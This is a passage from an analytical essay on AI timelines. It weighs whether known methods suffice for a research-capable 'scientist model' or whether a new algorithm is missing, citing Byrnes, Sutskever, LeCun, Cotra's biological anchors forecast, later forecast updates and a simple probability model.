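This waste matters mainly where examples are scarce and expensive, as they are in research. Human learning is therefore strong evidence that a better algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that Magma needs it. A model with enormous knowledge, many copies and extensive practice might do a scientist's work without learning the way a scientist does.

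### The case that something large is missing

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues mainly from the brain. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, science and rockets without any further change to the brain's design. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. Byrnes thinks developers make up for this with huge amounts of compute and research, but that this will never get them all the way to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

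An algorithm with this core might need very little compute. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a system to human level from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that would cost roughly $50,000. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of organisations and people could then build superintelligence. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. An advance like this would belong in every row of the table, and Magma's fortune would make little difference.

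The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a profitable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this sort are rare, but gives exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier. Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped prove it in November 2026. The long wait for a proof supports the point that an idea can escape everyone for a long time, but the AI that helped was the kind Byrnes expects to fall short.

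Byrnes's estimate of the compute needed depends on opinions about how the brain computes that most neuroscientists couldn't confirm or refute. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* complains that its most controversial claims are backed only by intuition. Another commenter, who has modelled deeper parts of the brain, suspects that the main thing language models lack is an equivalent of those parts, and expects advanced AI to be a language model with extra components. According to a reply on the Alignment Forum copy of the post, developers could combine a brain-like algorithm with 10²⁶ FLOP of imitation. In that case, a company with a large cluster would keep its advantage.

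Byrnes's essay simply asserts that language models won't be enough, and says we should find out quite soon. Byrnes hasn't given up the idea, and the more recent *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* again presents "brainlike AGI" as a qualitatively different next generation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do practically any mental work a person can.)

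Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, expects less of a break with current methods. In a podcast interview with Patel in November 2025, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in hours, without a long list of scored tasks. According to TheSequence, Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and a return to research "with big computers". He guessed that a system that learns as people do was 5 to 20 years away.

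TheSequence also gives a reason to doubt that a new age has begun. Leading models of 2026 still use Transformers, often with mixtures of experts, and most of their headline gains came from data, longer context, reinforcement learning, memory and tools. Known designs could still be improved. But this doesn't answer Sutskever's complaint about generalisation, because a company can keep improving a model by training it in one field after another without making it generalise better.

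LeCun objects to what language models predict. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, which predict how an action will change a situation. His preferred designs predict a compact description of what happens next rather than every pixel. A system could then plan by comparing the likely results of different actions, without predicting irrelevant details such as the movement of each leaf in the background. This is a plausible way to build better robots. It is less clear that the scientist model needs it, because that model only has to work at a computer, and developers can also train ordinary networks on video.

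Sutton would change the goal of training as well as the design. He objects that language models learn to copy people instead of learning from the results of their own actions, and this objection would also apply to a world model that stopped learning after release. But models that began by imitating people have since made discoveries in mathematics, so imitation evidently doesn't limit them to the level of the people they copied, at least where a program can check the result.

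Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a position between these critics and the people who think scaling is enough. In December 2025 he said developers should push scaling as far as it will go, because scaled-up models will be at least a key component of AGI and could be all of it. He suspected AGI would also take one or two more breakthroughs.

New Savanna's *The Paradox of Contemporary AI* (2026) criticises the industry as an intellectual monoculture built around scaling. If that is right, the lack of a rival method is weaker evidence that none exists, because so few people with large budgets are looking for one. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that a rival is needed. He argues that companies would have adopted AI much faster if it had the abilities of human workers. Following Byrnes, he compares AI with skilled immigrants, who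 fit into an economy almost immediately. This is a good argument that the models of 2025 fell short of human workers, but it doesn't show whether they needed a new algorithm or just more training.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, accepts for the sake of argument that language models aren't enough and asks how new the next method would have to be. He lists the landmark discoveries behind current models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, learning from human feedback in 2022 and long reasoning in 2024. A successor that branched off after 2017 would keep most of what developers already know. The missing piece could arrive within a few years if it is as small as some of the later discoveries, but it could take decades if it requires going back to the beginning.

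### Learning that lasts

Many of these complaints concern the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep getting better at a job while doing it. Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and doubted that anyone would solve it within a few years. Transformer reports that Sutskever agreed on the podcast. Amodei was more optimistic, saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it looked.

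The simplest approach is to keep running gradient descent on whatever the model meets after its release. The trouble is forgetting. Suppose a single parameter θ serves two tasks, with losses of

(θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)².

Training on the first task sets θ to 1 and reduces that task's loss to zero. Training only on the second task then moves θ to −1, which raises the first task's loss to 4. Training on both together would set θ to 0, with a loss of 1 on each. A large network has enough parameters to do both tasks well, but training only on new data doesn't preserve the parameter values the old task depends on.

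Vetcha (2026) reports that current language models still forget some of what they learned earlier when they are trained on new examples. This happens whether developers adjust all the parameters or use LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of additional parameters. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, but this takes more compute and doesn't help a model learn a lesson from one experience.

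Notes avoid the problem because they don't change the model's parameters. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that better memory files, summaries and use of long texts will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It reports that Claude could ignore an irrelevant note, while Kimi K2.5 kept bringing it up. That weakness looks fixable with ordinary training. Skills that are hard to write down would still be a problem.

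Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a fixed network can't acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating people who have it. If a system really kept learning, the learning would come from the code that gathers new data and runs gradient descent in a loop. This seems right, but it is a limited problem for Magma, which can write such a loop with known methods. If regular retraining and good notes are enough, Magma needs engineering and money, but it may need to discover a new algorithm if the scientist model has to take a lasting lesson from each expensive experiment without damaging its other skills.

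### AI as the discoverer

AI might make the missing discovery itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggests that 2027 could bring a sudden run of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, when OpenAI's results arrived one after another in a single chat thread. Deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but people in the field have often missed simple insights for years.

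The mistaken rule for balancing model size and data lasted for two years, although correcting it required no new mathematics. Someone with enough time to question every standard practice might find more such mistakes, and a company can run many copies of a model continuously on that work. Training research also has a measurable goal, which is a lower loss on unseen text.

But mathematicians can often check ideas far more cheaply than AI researchers can. A computer can check 1,000 formal proofs for very little money. Testing 1,000 training ideas would cost about $25 million with 10²² FLOP each, and $2.5 billion with 10²⁴ FLOP each. A proof is also valid at any scale, whereas an algorithm that does better in a small test may do worse in a large one. Correcting the 2020 rule took a set of expensive training runs, so even if a model had flagged the possible mistake, confirming it would have had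 to wait for the results.

AI could still make such a search much cheaper by choosing better experiments, and compute is less of an obstacle for algorithms that show their value early. Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that a brain-like algorithm that needed little compute would be quick to test. If it exists, researchers could try thousands of versions on an ordinary cluster. The difficulty would be knowing which versions to try, and Byrnes expects language models to help with this only in the way earlier software tools did. That expectation looks too pessimistic given the models' record in mathematics.

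Pachocki's avalanche might also solve a different problem from the one Magma has. Advances in pretraining would lower the loss for a given amount of compute and might lead to new abilities, but they wouldn't necessarily let a model learn from its own experiments or judge which question is worth asking. Reed (2026) claims more broadly, in *The Goodhart Singularity*, that automating AI research won't be sufficient for superintelligence. Companies could also choose to go slower, since Pachocki doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will advance fast enough for them to use the full acceleration.

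### A forecast based on compute

Cotra's 2020 forecast shows how much an unknown algorithm can affect the predicted date of advanced AI. She estimated how much compute the methods of 2020 would need to train a transformative model, meaning one with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She then projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, chips would get cheaper and companies would increase their spending.

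Since nobody knew how much compute to aim for, Cotra spread her bets over several comparisons with biology:

| Basis for the compute needed | Weight |
|---|---|
| A network comparable to a brain, with feedback after at most about 17 minutes of experience | 20% |
| The same, with feedback after up to 12 days | 30% |
| The same, with feedback after up to 32 years | 15% |
| A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
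| The computation a brain does in a human lifetime | 5% |
| The computation of all animal brains during evolution | 10% |
| None of these would be enough | 10% |

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that Cotra estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. She explicitly allowed for the possibility that the approaches she modelled would fail, and also considered the chance that a route needing less compute would succeed sooner.

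Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought this approach couldn't give a date. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the date depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first with any confidence. He notes that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He thinks the brain's use of computation is an equally poor guide, because an AI system would use computation in a completely different way.

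Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Applied to the past, the assumption seemed to imply that researchers using pre-2017 methods could have matched GPT-2 with only about twice the compute, which he found absurd. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and Transformers supports him, suggesting a gap of 77-fold or more at that scale. But Yudkowsky also failed to predict which algorithm would matter next. He gave mixture-of-experts designs as an example of a technique he didn't expect to go anywhere, and many of the strongest models now use them.

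Cotra's date now looks much too late. Alexander's review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), finds that she was close on spending and chip prices but badly wrong on algorithms. She had assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI's later estimate was 200 percent, or threefold. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the expected 3.6-fold. If growth stayed constant, crossing 12 orders of magnitude would take

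12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

at the expected rate, but only

12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

at the faster one.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for a transformative model because she thought researchers would improve more quickly on a narrow benchmark. Alexander blames the choice of benchmark, since progress on an easy task can be much slower than progress at the frontier. Gains that grow with compute may also be part of the explanation. A halving every 16 months is about a 1.7-fold gain each year, close to the 1.6-fold gain that Gundlach's group later found for language models with data and size held fixed.

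Alexander thinks that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has arrived, but he credits Yudkowsky's broader argument that either deep learning would succeed early or people would find something better before the 2050s. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* gives Yudkowsky more credit, arguing that letting models reason at length was exactly the sort of change that upsets a forecast based on training compute. A commenter replies that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training. Cotra's timing was clearly wrong whichever of them is right, but it is harder to say that an unknown algorithm caused the error, because reasoning models are a borderline case of a new algorithm.

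*Takeoff speeds update* revised a 2023 model by Davidson that had predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Accounting for faster growth in compute and efficiency moved the date to late 2034. The update then added a guess that AI could already do 1 to 10 percent of AI research tasks, which lowered the estimated compute requirement about ten-thousandfold and moved the date to around 2030. This second change depends on the guess and on an assumed relationship between compute and automation, so the forecast could still be wrong if some ability doesn't come with more compute.

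More recent forecasts have mostly moved to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. A simple model by Thomas Kwa in METR's *Notes* predicts 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

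Some people who think an idea is missing still expect AGI fairly soon. Patel expected it within a decade or two, and Byrnes thought it would probably take 5 to 25 years. These forecasts are later than those of people who trust current methods, but much earlier than Cotra's original median.

### How much a missing idea changes the odds

A simple calculation shows why. Let *k* be the chance that known methods are enough to build the scientist model within *n* years. If they aren't, let *d* be the chance each year that someone finds the missing advance. The overall chance of success is

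*k* + (1 − *k*) × (1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ).

With an invented 60 percent for *k*, 10 percent for *d* and a period of five years, this gives

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.76.

The missing advance has about a 41 percent chance of turning up in time, which adds 16 points to the original 60. Other guesses give very different results:

| Chance that known methods suffice | 2% yearly chance of the advance | 10% yearly chance | 30% yearly chance |
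|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 59% | 88% |
| 60% | 64% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 91% | 94% | 98% |

Someone who gives known methods a 30 percent chance of being enough but expects discoveries to come quickly should be more confident of success than someone who gives them 60 percent and expects hardly any discoveries. So two people can disagree strongly about whether known methods are enough and still expect the scientist model at about the same time.

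Alexander's list of landmarks gives a very rough check on the yearly chance. It includes three discoveries in the 14 years after 2010, or about one every five years. But Alexander chose the landmarks with hindsight, and a particular missing idea could take much longer than average to find. The list has a 43-year gap between networks with several layers and modern deep learning.

Pachocki's avalanche would raise the yearly chance. If that chance were 10 percent in the first year and 30 percent in each of the next four, the advance would have a 78 percent chance of arriving within five years, and the overall chance would rise from 76 to 91 percent. However, the two inputs aren't independent. If known methods are too weak to produce the scientist model, the AI researchers built with them may also be too weak to find what is missing. People might search harder once scaling had clearly failed,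 but by then some of the five years would have passed.

The calculation also assumes that a single discovery is enough and that a company can use it immediately. Suppose two advances are missing and nobody can start looking for the second until a year after finding the first. At 10 percent a year, the chance of finding both within five years is about 8 percent, and the overall result drops to 63 percent. If one advance is enough but takes two years to turn into a working model, only discoveries in the first three years count, and the overall result is 71 percent.

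Some obstacles would affect both routes. Good grading for research might be impossible to buy, chips might become scarce, or governments might stop the largest training runs. If there were a 20 percent chance of something like this, the original 76 percent would fall to 61 percent. Adding the two-year delay would lower it to 57 percent, below the 60 percent the calculation started with.
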